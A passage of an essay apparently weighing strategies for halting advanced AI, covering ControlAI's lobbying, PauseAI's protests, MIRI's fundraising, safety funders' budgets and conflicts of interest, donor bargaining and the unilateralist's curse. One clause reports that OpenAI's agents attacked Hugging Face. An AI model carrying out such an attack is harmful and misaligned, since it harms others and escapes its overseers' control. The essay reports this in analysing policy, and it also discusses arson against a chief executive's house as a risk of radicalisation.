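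ControlAI also says it describes the risks "without mincing words", and about half the British politicians it briefs still sign its statement. So bluntness doesn't seem to put off most of those who agree to a meeting. This doesn't show that bluntness works better than tact, since ControlAI didn't give a randomly chosen half of them a softer briefing. The statement is also fairly mild, so ControlAI's success rate is a poor guide to how many of the same people would endorse a worldwide shutdown if MIRI asked them to.

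A commenter on MIRI's strategy, who put the risk of extinction below 20%, complained that MIRI rarely makes predictions that people could check before the disaster. A politician who takes a blunt message seriously may ask for this kind of evidence, which candour does not provide.

### What the polls measure

Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. Transformer mentions a 2026 NBC News poll in which voters gave AI a lower net rating (positive minus negative views) than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Neither result shows whether voters would support a halt. Someone can dislike AI because it floods the internet with rubbish, or think it is moving too fast, without wanting the government to stop it.

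Questions about superintelligence itself measure support for a halt more directly. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. That is impressive support for something like a halt, but "until it is proven safe" is an easy condition to agree with. People might have answered differently if the question had mentioned slower medical progress or China continuing to develop AI.

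Agreeing with a pollster is also much easier than changing one's vote. Suppose 64% of voters favour a ban, but only 2% would switch to a candidate for backing it and 1% would switch away. A politician who backs the ban gains a net one point, and may lose more if the AI industry pays for advertisements against them. Leading the Future, a pro-AI campaign fund, has reported raising more than $75 million.

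American voters did act on one AI issue, data centres, in November 2026. Landes reports that local ballots included roughly 45 data-centre measures, and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. The voters' main concerns were electricity bills, noise and pressure on local infrastructure, which fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding about present harms. People will vote against AI companies over harms that affect them locally, but they may be less willing to support a treaty.

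### What a supporter costs

lgonza's assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns by counting staff rather than money. The table shows the three most useful comparisons. The figures per member of staff follow from the assessment's estimates of supporters, time and staff.

| Campaign | Supporters per year | Staff working on Parliament | Supporters per member of staff per year | Result |
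|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 94 | About 3 | 31 | Two debates, an amendment, a bill |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 | Wide support for a bill |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 | Contributed to the referendum |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 | Climate Change Act 2008 |

The assessment ranks ControlAI above Zero Hour for efficiency, but this holds only if Zero Hour had at least about one and a half staff. Signatures per member of staff are evidently a poor measure of how close a campaign is to winning, because the Big Ask looks the least efficient of the four but is the only one that got its law. Friends of the Earth ran it with around 200,000 letter-writers and a coalition of more than 100 organisations, and asked most MPs only to sign a motion. The campaign also started when most people already accepted that climate change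 was real.

Three people working for 16 months spent about eight working days per signature. If each person cost £100,000 a year, an invented figure, a signature would cost about £3,200. July's march took four hours of 200 to 400 people's time, or 100 to 200 working days, about the time it took to get 12 to 25 signatures. But the marchers gave up a Saturday afternoon, which most of them couldn't have spent briefing an MP.

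A donor choosing between campaigning and work inside AI companies needs to know how much it costs to raise q by one percentage point, and counts of signatures or marchers can't be converted into that cost. With the earlier illustrative figures, even a campaign that raised q by a hundredth of a percentage point would save, on average, 400,000 of the eight billion people now alive. No one could tell from ControlAI's record whether it has had an effect of that size or none at all.

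### Whether the two methods help each other

ControlAI partly credits its British support to thousands of messages from the public. lgonza estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers directly produced only 5 to 10 supporters, or at least 1,000 emails per supporter, so briefings did far more to win signatures. Emails and marches might still matter more when politicians have to vote, because an MP risks much more by opposing their own government than by signing a mild statement.

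Protest also brings in allies with other priorities. Trazzi quotes Alexander's estimate that about half the participants in the July protest would come from "random anti-data-center-type groups". Some people in AI safety fear that such concerns will push extinction risk out of any eventual law. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't settle this, since they tested whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms, not the reverse. In November, according to Common Dreams, Sanders asked the new Democratic majority for a moratorium on data centres, a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Congress could satisfy the anti-data-centre groups by passing the moratorium and leave out the other two measures.

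Campaigners' demands can also undermine one another. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, argues that merely slowing AI development would do nothing to prevent extinction. Marchers who ask for a pause until stronger safeguards exist may get the kind of slowdown he considers useless.

Lobbying provokes opposition. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) attacked the American bill because the British group ControlAI had helped with it, using money from an early Anthropic investor. The article repeats a claim that the bill "was drafted in London", but the quotation it offers as proof shows only that ControlAI was consulted. Miotti does say that ControlAI shared a draft of its own with congressional offices. A large, visible American movement would make this attack less convincing, because critics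 would find it harder to blame the bill on a few outsiders.

Lobbying and protest might work best at different times. Lobbyists can draft legislation while few people are paying attention. ControlAI helped write an emergency shutdown amendment four months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and it had a bill ready for Sobel in September. Protesters have more to gain just after a shock, when they can turn public attention into calls and letters to politicians, but only a few dozen people protested in San Francisco that September.

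## What funders have paid for, and why

Philanthropists who worry about AI spend most of their money on technical safety research and very little on campaigns for a halt. Much of that research happens in nonprofits and universities, but like work inside AI companies, it is mostly meant to raise n, the chance of surviving without a halt.

### The largest funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (finding and training people to work on the problem), and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed slightly more in August 2026 alone than in all of 2025.

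Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The funder's staff have also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, where Shlegeris and Greenblatt work, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress.

Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder of work that doesn't seek a halt, is hurrying because it thinks AI could transform the world within a few years. It also expects new donors, and wants organisations to have hired and planned before they arrive. It thinks many employees of frontier AI companies could do more good by starting their own safety projects, and has set up a programme to find and fund founders. It is therefore encouraging some people to leave the companies to do research, though not to campaign.

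The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates what each of the main funders gives to AI safety. The table shows the seven that expect to give the most in 2026.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Wealthy donors it advises |
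| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | $20 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |

Including a few smaller funders, the total is about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. These figures are rough because the *Bulletin* estimated Longview's total by doubling what Longview moved in the first half of the year, and because some grants are counted twice where one funder gave money to another.

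The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The *Bulletin* lists speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches among his priorities. In 2025 SFF recommended grants of $34.33 million, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counts about $29 million of that as AI work. The biggest grant in *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* was $2.0 million for the AI Futures Project. MIRI got $1.6 million, mostly as a promise to match other donations. The published list, which covers most of the round, includes neither PauseAI nor ControlAI, although Tallinn favours restrictions on AI.

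The Future of Life Institute makes grants and runs its own campaigns. According to its *Financial Statements* for 2025, it received $45.2 million in contributions, nearly all from the Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit whose board includes the institute's executive director. The institute gave away $26.7 million and spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications. The accounts don't name the grantees or show how much of the marketing called for a halt. Some of it probably did, because the institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence. A tenth of the $5.8 million would roughly equal everything PauseAI has spent since 2023.

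### Sums by route

Nobody publishes a breakdown by route, so the next table collects the clearest figures for each one.

| Route | Recorded sums |
|---|---|
| Technical safety | Coefficient Giving: $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 |
| Policy work short of a halt | SFF: $2.9 million in 2025 for four research groups |
| Halt advocacy | MIRI: $16.3 million raised between December 2025 and early 2026; PauseAI: under $600,000 since 2023 |
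| Human intelligence enhancement | SFF: $667,000 in 2025, and $2–4 million planned for 2026 |

The first row includes some spending on security and fieldbuilding. The second row greatly understates total funding for policy work because it covers only SFF's grants to GovAI, the RAND Corporation's technology and security centre, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Coefficient Giving also has its own AI policy staff in Washington.

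A single technical group can raise more than MIRI and PauseAI together. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That is nearly twice the $16.3 million MIRI raised between December 2025 and early 2026.

The $667,000 for enhancement went to Ovelle Bio, a company trying to make human eggs from stem cells. The difficulty of doing this is one of the main obstacles to the stronger embryo methods. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) set aside $2–4 million for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", the same amount as for each of climate change and animal welfare. SFF expects to give $20–40 million in total that year, so enhancement's share would rise from about 2% to about 10%.

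The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* justifies funding enhancement on the grounds that it would help people "keep pace with AI", both economically and ecologically. Yudkowsky and Soares consider keeping pace hopeless and want enhancement only during a halt, so they could welcome the grants but reject the reason for them. The grants are also small compared with the only available guess at the cost of strong reproductive methods, which starts at $200 million, or fifty years of funding at $4 million a year.

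### MIRI's fundraiser

In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million (MIRI, 2025). The target included $1.6 million from SFF that MIRI would receive only if other donors matched it. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and $8 million in 2026, and wanted two years of spending in reserve.

About 350 donors gave $1.8 million to MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Matching funds brought the total to $3.4 million, or 57% of the target. More than half of the donors were new, but returning donors gave 62% of the money. MIRI says a fall in cryptocurrency prices may be one reason it didn't raise more, since cryptocurrency owners have often been generous to it.

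In January an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser, and shortly afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million. He provided 61% of the $16.3 million total, while the 350 donors together provided 11%. MIRI can afford its plans for the next two years largely because of Moskovitz's gift.

MIRI doesn't say why Moskovitz gave. In comments written before Coefficient Giving changed its name, he had criticised the rationalists' norms and said that he couldn't choose the effective altruism community's norms but "I can control whether I fuel it". MIRI is about as close to the rationalists as an organisation can be, so he must have cared more about its work on superintelligence than about those norms, or his concern had faded. He also said that many of the people who made grants with his money disagreed with him, so his gift to MIRI is weak evidence that Coefficient Giving will start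 funding campaigns for a halt.

His money had reached MIRI before. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written site that cites Open Philanthropy's records, reports a $7.7 million grant in 2020, mostly from the organisation's main funders. MIRI was a research institute then, but it had become a campaigning one by the time of the 2026 gift.

### The budgets of PauseAI and ControlAI

PauseAI has spent under $600,000 in total since 2023, for work in more than 15 countries, according to Da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. These figures don't cover PauseAI US, the separate organisation that Holly Elmore runs. In June 2026 PauseAI had enough money to last until October.

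Da Rui and Fournes describe three possible budgets for PauseAI. With $300,000 a year, it could keep its executive team and hold two conferences. With about $1 million, it could hire a policy director, a fundraiser and two regional organisers, and help start new national groups. With $3.5 million, it could employ five regional organisers, station lobbyists in important capitals, and pay for advertising. The largest budget is less than half of what MIRI plans to spend in 2026.

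Fournes, who runs PauseAI, is more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years. He was asking for money, so donors may want to discount that figure. He doesn't estimate how likely the movement would be to win a pause.

These grant records contain no budget for ControlAI. It has the equivalent of about four people lobbying the British Parliament and the US Congress, which would cost about £420,000 a year at the invented salary cost of £100,000 each used earlier. Its total budget must be larger, because it also works in Canada and Germany and runs a public campaign.

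### Reasons to give and reasons not to

Most funders explain what they support and say little about what they turn down. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", so it can concentrate on its most important bets, but it doesn't discuss campaigns for a halt. So the objections to funding such campaigns come mainly from other people, including campaigners who hear them when they ask for money.

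Da Rui and Fournes reply to four objections to campaigning for a pause: public opinion hardly affects decisions like this, nobody can build a strong movement in time, a mass movement might polarise the issue or turn against AI in general, and a pause is impossible anyway. They answer the objection about public opinion by saying that politicians who already agree still need voters behind them. A member of the European Parliament told PauseAI that she shared its view but needed more public support. PauseAI guards against polarisation and a turn against AI in general by requiring its national groups to follow a common mission, and it can withdraw their right to use its name.

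They call the fourth objection self-fulfilling, because people who think nobody can stop the race don't try to stop it. This is partly right, since donors who won't fund a campaign because they expect it to fail make failure more likely. But money can affect only some of the conditions for a halt. In the earlier chain of invented probabilities, if the chance that Washington wants a halt rose from 40% to 50%, q would rise only from 5% to 6.3%, because China would still have to agree and inspections would still have to work.

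The best argument for funding campaigns is that few people do. If $1 billion of safety research raised n by one percentage point, it would add 0.95 points to the chance of survival on the earlier illustrative figures, or 0.00095 points per million dollars. A million dollars for PauseAI would do as much good if it raised q by 0.0019 points, or about one chance in 53,000. The billionth dollar of research probably achieves less than the average dollar, which strengthens the case for PauseAI. But a bigger budget might not help, and a campaign that alienated officials could lower q.

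Some small donors fund campaigns for a halt because they think alignment research will probably not succeed in time. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, one such donor decided that the best hope was advocacy for regulation to pause or slow AI.

Reputation matters more to large funders. AI companies and cautious politicians may stop talking to a foundation known for paying protesters, and opponents can cite the grants in their attacks, as they cited ControlAI's help when they attacked the Sanders–Casar bill. American tax law also heavily penalises private foundations that earmark grants for lobbying, so some would avoid funding work like ControlAI's even if they admired it.

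Other funders may not want a halt. Schmidt Sciences funds safety research, but the *Bulletin* describes its wider AI programme as more concerned with beneficial uses and faster progress. A donor with those aims would have no reason to fund a campaign to stop frontier development, even if it were certain to succeed.

Pause advocates suspect that the discussion is rigged against them, and one tells effective altruists in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that "you just define the game" so that the case for advocacy can't win. Funders do tend to prefer measurable results, and a safety team can publish a paper long before a campaign can produce a treaty. MIRI also has trouble offering funders measurable results. When a critic asked for its outputs and costs, an employee, speaking personally, replied that MIRI tries unusual things that each have a small chance of working, and that donors who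 want a specific product should give it less.

### Bensinger and Alexander on plain speech

In 2026 Rob Bensinger, who has worked for MIRI, explained on X why he considered the effective altruism movement only about 55% likely to have had a good effect on AI risk. He wrote that it had been a major early source of money and staff for two of the leading AI companies. He also accused effective altruists of holding back their real views on AI, and complained that people around Dario Amodei and Open Philanthropy played down their fears to avoid looking like alarmists and to gain political influence.

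Bensinger thought that funders who kept their views quiet for the sake of access had the burden of proof backwards. In his view, they wanted proof that alignment was impossible before they would worry, and proof that governments could cooperate before they would try for a treaty. He argued that an engineer has to show that a bridge is safe, and that governments are "incredibly trigger-happy about banning things". If he is right, these funders gave up a chance to persuade the public, and doing so might have made a halt more likely.

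Scott Alexander replied that the people in question had spoken plainly. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, had put his probability of doom at 50% and said that if everyone thought as he did, they would probably pause AI. Amodei had given a 25% chance of things going really badly. In Alexander's view, these men don't believe that every plan except a pause is hopeless, so they don't say it. He also doubted that any government had ever banned something as valuable and as far along as AI.

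He then accused MIRI of helping to start the race by introducing DeepMind to its funders and getting Sam Altman and Elon Musk interested in AI. He argued that if pessimists had kept careful people out of the companies, the world would have gained perhaps two years but would also have recognized the danger later, so the extra time would have been worth nothing. He wanted to support campaigns for a pause, but feared they would spend any money they got attacking other safety advocates.

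Shlegeris thought both men had misdescribed the people involved. He had never felt pressure from Open Philanthropy's AI staff to play down his fears, and he thought MIRI used very little of its support to attack anyone. He didn't want MIRI to have more influence because he thought it was wrong about the risk, argued badly and gave bad advice. A funder could decline to support MIRI for the same reason without being timid.

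Oliver Habryka thought Bensinger's description was somewhat unfair but reasonably accurate for Anthropic's leaders and, as far as he could guess, for the current head of Coefficient Giving. Bensinger apologised for his sloppy, sarcastic wording and accepted that many of the funder's staff held sensible views, but he stood by much of his criticism of the movement's culture. Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists.

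Nobody in the argument produced a rejected grant application or an instruction to keep quiet. Karnofsky's public statements are good evidence that not everyone at Open Philanthropy hid their fears, but they don't show whether the organisation would have funded people who wanted to say the same things more loudly and demand a ban.

### Ties to AI companies

Several of these funders have invested in, or have friends at, the companies whose work a halt would stop. According to Anthropic's announcement, Tallinn led its first funding round in 2021, and the other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and Macroscopic, which then had a different name. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, joined OpenAI's board.

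A halt would probably make Anthropic shares worth much less, while a grant for alignment research might help the company. That gives an investor a reason to prefer the research, perhaps without noticing it. But Tallinn and Moskovitz also provided about 70% of the money MIRI raised that winter, so investing in Anthropic evidently doesn't stop someone from funding a campaign against the race.

The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict of interest. It owns a large part of OpenAI, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's AI resilience programme, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. The programme could do a lot of good in those areas, but it would probably not fund campaigns for OpenAI to stop developing AI.

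More such money may come from Anthropic's co-founders and staff. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. Some of them may fund campaigns for a halt, as Tallinn and Moskovitz have. But the pledges will be worth most if Anthropic keeps growing, and a successful halt would reduce their value.

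Funders also have ties to some of the groups they support. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, MIRI's chief executive and its president, were two of the twelve people who evaluated SFF's 2025 applications. Their panel recommended only $46,000 for MIRI, so they don't seem to have steered much money to their employer. A different panel, whose three members included Zvi, recommended the rest of MIRI's funding in that round.

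### What grant records leave out

A list of grants doesn't show who applied and was rejected. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) may have turned down PauseAI and ControlAI in 2025, or they may not have applied. Impressing the evaluators doesn't guarantee a grant either. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends more grants than Tallinn was willing to pay for, in the hope that other donors will make them.

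A project may also go unfunded because no grantmaker had time to assess it. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving staff member says that when the organization hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. A small, unfamiliar campaign may lose out to a known research group only because it takes longer to check.

Some grants never become public, and the *Bulletin*'s 2025 estimate excludes Coefficient Giving's private AI safety grants. Anonymous donations, such as the $2.9 million to MIRI, add to the uncertainty. Most grants also support an organisation as a whole. MIRI still does a little technical research, so not all the money it raised pays for halt advocacy. A policy group that publicly asks for modest rules may privately hope they lead to a halt.

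Motives are even harder to infer from the records. A foundation that never funds protest may think protest is useless, fear for its reputation, or believe that a halt would be a mistake. If it thinks protest is useless, PauseAI might change its mind by showing better results, but those results wouldn't address the other two reasons.

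## Dividing effort among people with different estimates

Most of the donors, campaigners and safety researchers in this dispute want humanity to survive, but they disagree about q, h and n. Suppose that three donors, Ana, Ben and Chloe, have $10 million each. They agree that $10 million would raise q by 0.2 percentage points if spent on campaigning, n by 0.1 points if spent on work inside AI companies, or h by 0.6 points if spent on enhancement. These figures, and the donors' estimates below, are invented.

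Ana thinks a halt would probably save humanity and a race would probably kill it. Ben expects careful companies to do nearly as well without a halt as with one. Chloe gives a halt the best odds of the three, but thinks today's researchers would waste it. The last three columns show how many percentage points each donor thinks $10 million would add to the chance of survival.

| | q | h | n | Campaigning | Inside-lab work | Enhancement |
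|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.140 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| Ben | 5% | 50% | 45% | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.030 |
| Chloe | 15% | 20% | 5% | 0.030 | 0.085 | 0.090 |
| Average | 10% | 50% | 20% | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.060 |

If they act alone, Ana funds campaigning, Ben funds work inside AI companies and Chloe funds enhancement. Each can then use their own estimates to value all $30 million. By Ana's estimates, her own gift is worth 0.140 points, Ben's 0.090 and Chloe's 0.060, for a total of 0.290.

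They could instead average their estimates. Inside-lab work has the highest average estimate, so it would get all $30 million. If all three sincerely adopted the averages, they would agree this was the best plan. By Ana's original estimates, though, it is worse than acting alone.

They could also keep their own estimates and bargain. Inside-lab work is the second choice of both Ana and Chloe, so Chloe offers to move all her money there if Ana moves half of hers. Both expect a net gain from the trade. Ana thinks her own move would lose 0.025 points and Chloe's would gain 0.030, while Chloe thinks her own move would lose 0.005 and Ana's would gain 0.0275.

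| Gain in survival, by each donor's own estimates | Each funds a favourite | They average | They bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.290 | 0.270 | 0.295 |
| Ben | 0.135 | 0.285 | 0.243 |
| Chloe | 0.205 | 0.255 | 0.228 |

If any one of the three is right about q, h and n, the bargain gives humanity a better chance than separate giving. The terms are still negotiable. Ana gains as long as she moves less than $6 million, and Chloe gains as long as Ana moves more than about $0.9 million. Ben gains the most and gives up nothing. If he put $2 million of his own money into campaigning, Ana's gain would triple, and he and Chloe would still be better off than without a deal.

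### Trading without agreeing

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord describes similar deals between people with different values. In one example, a vegetarian agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if her friend, who already gives to the poor, stops eating meat. Both think the deal makes the world better. Ana, Ben and Chloe share a goal, so their deal isn't strictly a moral trade, but Ord notes that different beliefs also give people reasons to trade, as they do on the stock market.

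He also considers people whose gifts cancel out. Two colleagues plan to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a fight over gun control, and do better by both giving to Oxfam instead. Even if each thinks their own side uses money twice as well, each should value the two gifts together at only $500 to their side. Both should switch if each thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign. Pessimists could waste money in the same way if one donor paid to place safety researchers in AI companies while another paid for advertisements urging them to resign.

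The main obstacle is trust. Chloe can show Ana her receipts, but she can't prove that she wasn't about to give up on enhancement anyway. Ord calls this a problem of counterfactual trust and thinks contracts can't solve it. The problem is smallest in short deals between people who know each other's character. Chloe might also exaggerate her enthusiasm for enhancement to get more in return for abandoning it.

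Some pessimists would refuse this bargain. A donor who thinks it wrong to help an AI company in any way can't agree to pay for work inside one, whatever she gets in return. She might still agree to fund safety research at a university.

### Why a group should spread its money

The example assumes that the third $10 million spent on a route buys as much as the first. In practice, the best projects usually get money first and later ones achieve less. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky guessed that for many causes, at the scale of a large foundation, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. If the good done rises smoothly, doubling with each tenfold increase in money, the last dollar of the larger budget does a fifth as much good as the last dollar of the smaller one. A route that already had a hundred times the budget of another should then get the next dollar only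 if it looked more than 25 times as good at equal funding.

Worldview diversification means putting substantial money behind each worldview that a funder finds plausible. A worldview is a set of debatable beliefs, factual or moral, that favours a certain kind of giving. Karnofsky was comparing causes as different as farm animals and global catastrophes, but Ana's and Ben's estimates fit the definition too. In his illustration, one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, so a tenth of the budget does five units of good there and one unit anywhere else. Because returns diminish, putting the whole budget into the best worldview does only ten units, while spreading it evenly across all ten does fourteen.

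If the same curve applies and the first table shows the value of the first $10 million spent on each route, the best split by the three donors' average estimates is about $14 million for inside-lab work and $8 million for each of the other two routes. This split would do less than 1% more good than letting each donor fund their favourite. Giving all $30 million to inside-lab work would do about 40% less good. When returns diminish this fast, donors with different favourites already spread their money well and have little need to bargain.

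A $1,000 gift is too small to use up a route's best opportunities, so all of it should go wherever the next dollar does the most good, given what everyone else is funding. Karnofsky didn't think diversifying made sense even for someone giving $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident in one cause.

His former organisation now emphasises a different argument. According to Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the most compelling argument is that some moral outlooks can't be measured on a common scale. That argument doesn't apply to Ana, Ben and Chloe, who all measure success by survival. Only the argument from diminishing returns clearly applies to them.

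Karnofsky also imagined people agreeing on a rule before they knew which of them would be rich. They might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money would fund everyone's most important causes until returns fell sharply. By his rough figures, each person would lose about half of what they could otherwise achieve by their own standards if they became the rich one, but would gain far more if someone else did. Under such a rule, the biggest AI safety funder would pay for some halt campaigns even if its staff doubted them. But Karnofsky was thinking of people whose values would still differ after any amount of reflection, so a funder could reply that it owes less to people it believes are wrong about the odds.

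### Talent and displaced gifts

People with identical estimates should often do different work. Suppose a safety team and a campaign each have one vacancy. An engineer would contribute 5 units of good as a researcher or 6 as a lobbyist, while an experienced lobbyist would contribute 1 as a researcher or 4 as a lobbyist. The engineer is better at both jobs and would achieve more as a lobbyist. But together they contribute 9 units if the engineer does the research and the lobbyist lobbies, and only 7 if they swap. The engineer has a comparative advantage in research because the lobbyist would be a poor substitute there.

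Money raises a different problem, since one donor's gift can displace another's. Charity evaluators call this "funging", from "fungible". GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes two donors who would each be willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. Each has a reason to keep quiet and hope the other pays. *Philanthropic coordination* points out that both donors may then give to their second choices, leaving the charity they both like best with nothing.

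In 2014 GiveWell thought that SCI, a deworming charity, could use $6.3 million, while a donor who planned to give it $1 million thought it could use $8.3 million. If GiveWell counted the planned gift toward its own figure, SCI would end up with $6.3 million. If the donor had kept the plan secret, SCI would have received $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between these totals, at $6.8 million, so half of the gift replaced other money and half added to SCI's total.

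A large funder can avoid some of this by promising to fill a fixed share of each year's funding gap. But *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) warns that this may not work when an unfilled gap carries over to the next year. If the funder pays half of whatever remains each year, a dollar from someone else now could reduce the funder's gift next year by 50 cents.

Funging, in which one donor's gift displaces another's, matters most when the donors disagree. jefftk, in *Counterfactual Trust*, worries that a gift to a compromise charity may free other donors' money for things the giver values much less. If Ana funds a safety group that Ben would otherwise have funded, she has in effect funded Ben's next project. A gift to a campaign that no large funder will support displaces much less.

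### The most optimistic actor

Some actions need only one person to go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take the same step alone. Each makes an honest estimate of whether the step would do good. If it would do harm, the person who most overestimates its value may take it anyway. With N people, each with a chance p of wrongly thinking the step good, the chance that at least one takes it is

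1 − (1 − p)^N

If their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, and the step would do one unit of harm, each person has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten, even if nobody in the group is selfish or biased.

Founding another AI company fits this model fairly well. Suppose ten worried teams each estimate whether one more careful company would make the world safer, when it would actually make the world slightly less safe. At least one team will probably conclude that it would help. The founders' confidence is then weak evidence that they are right, because some team would probably have been that confident either way. Founders can also become very rich, which isn't part of the model and makes this mistake more likely.

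Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence before acting. They can also require a larger expected benefit when others could act too. In one version of the model, a lone actor needs only a positive estimate, while each of two actors needs an estimate of at least 0.54 units and each of four needs at least one unit. Or people can "comply in action, defy in thought", following the group's decision while keeping their own beliefs.

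A majority vote does well in the model, but somebody has to decide who votes. People who thought a project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who could do it leans towards yes. A vote among frontier AI companies would have this flaw, since it would exclude MIRI, which once meant to build AI itself. It would also exclude the billions of people the result would affect. Vitalik similarly complains that the Bay Area's AI thinkers have moved from a "large-coalition" to a "small-coalition" outlook. Alexander's second choice, a pact among careful companies, would be better than each founder deciding alone, but it would still leave the decision to people who had already chosen to build.

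Provocative campaigning has the same structure, since one group's stunt can damage every group's reputation. The number of people who could turn to violence is enormous. If 10,000 people fear extinction and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of concluding that an attack is justified, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. Transformer suggests that burning a chief executive's house might look like the lesser evil to a radicalised young man who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. PauseAI condemned the attack on Altman's house but had no power to block it.

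Other campaigners may be too timid. *The pro-Anthropic protest* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a demonstration at Anthropic's stock market flotation in November, where protesters wanted a ban on AI systems that can build more capable ones. A speaker shouted "shut it down!" to cheers, then grabbed the microphone again to explain that this meant only those systems. Tadepalli thought the protest was far too friendly to Anthropic. If protesters already hold back because they like the company's staff, asking them to defer more to their colleagues could make the campaign worse.

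*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this objection further, citing people who did great good by defying those around them, such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, and arguing that people already face plenty of pressure to conform. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access probably thought nobody should. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that Ellsberg could have counted the likely votes of outsiders too. An AI company employee who is thinking of warning the public could also count outsiders' likely votes.

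The objection is much stronger for speech than for founding a company, because other people can answer a mistaken warning but can't easily remove a new competitor from the race. A commenter on the same essay makes a similar point about technology in general, that people have more reason to guard against the curse as single actions become harder to reverse.

When everyone must agree, the curse is reversed, and one party's mistake can block a good pact. If a pact would do one unit of good and five parties must all sign, there is a 58% chance that at least one wrongly refuses. The conditional pledge that protesters wanted in March has this weakness. A company that is the only one refusing should therefore ask whether it has misjudged the pact.

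### How far to move towards other people's views

Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people with the same prior beliefs can't keep disagreeing once everyone knows everyone else's estimates. Real people have different prior beliefs and limited time, so the theorem doesn't mean Kokotajlo and Greenblatt must agree. But an outsider with no reason to trust one more than the other should probably settle on an estimate between theirs.

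Even then, the outsider has to choose how to combine the two estimates. In the earlier comparison of the two men's views, campaigning was the better choice if n was below 30%, at one assumed ratio of costs. The ordinary average of Kokotajlo's 10% and Greenblatt's 55% is 32.5%, which favours work inside a lab. The geometric mean of the odds, another common way to pool forecasts, gives 27%, which favours campaigning. Someone this close to the threshold should treat the routes as tied and choose by talent, or by what other people are neglecting.

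The answer also depends on whose estimates are included. A pessimist who consults only other pessimists will hardly change their estimate, but if a third person were almost sure that AI would turn out fine and put n at 95%, the ordinary average would rise to 53%.

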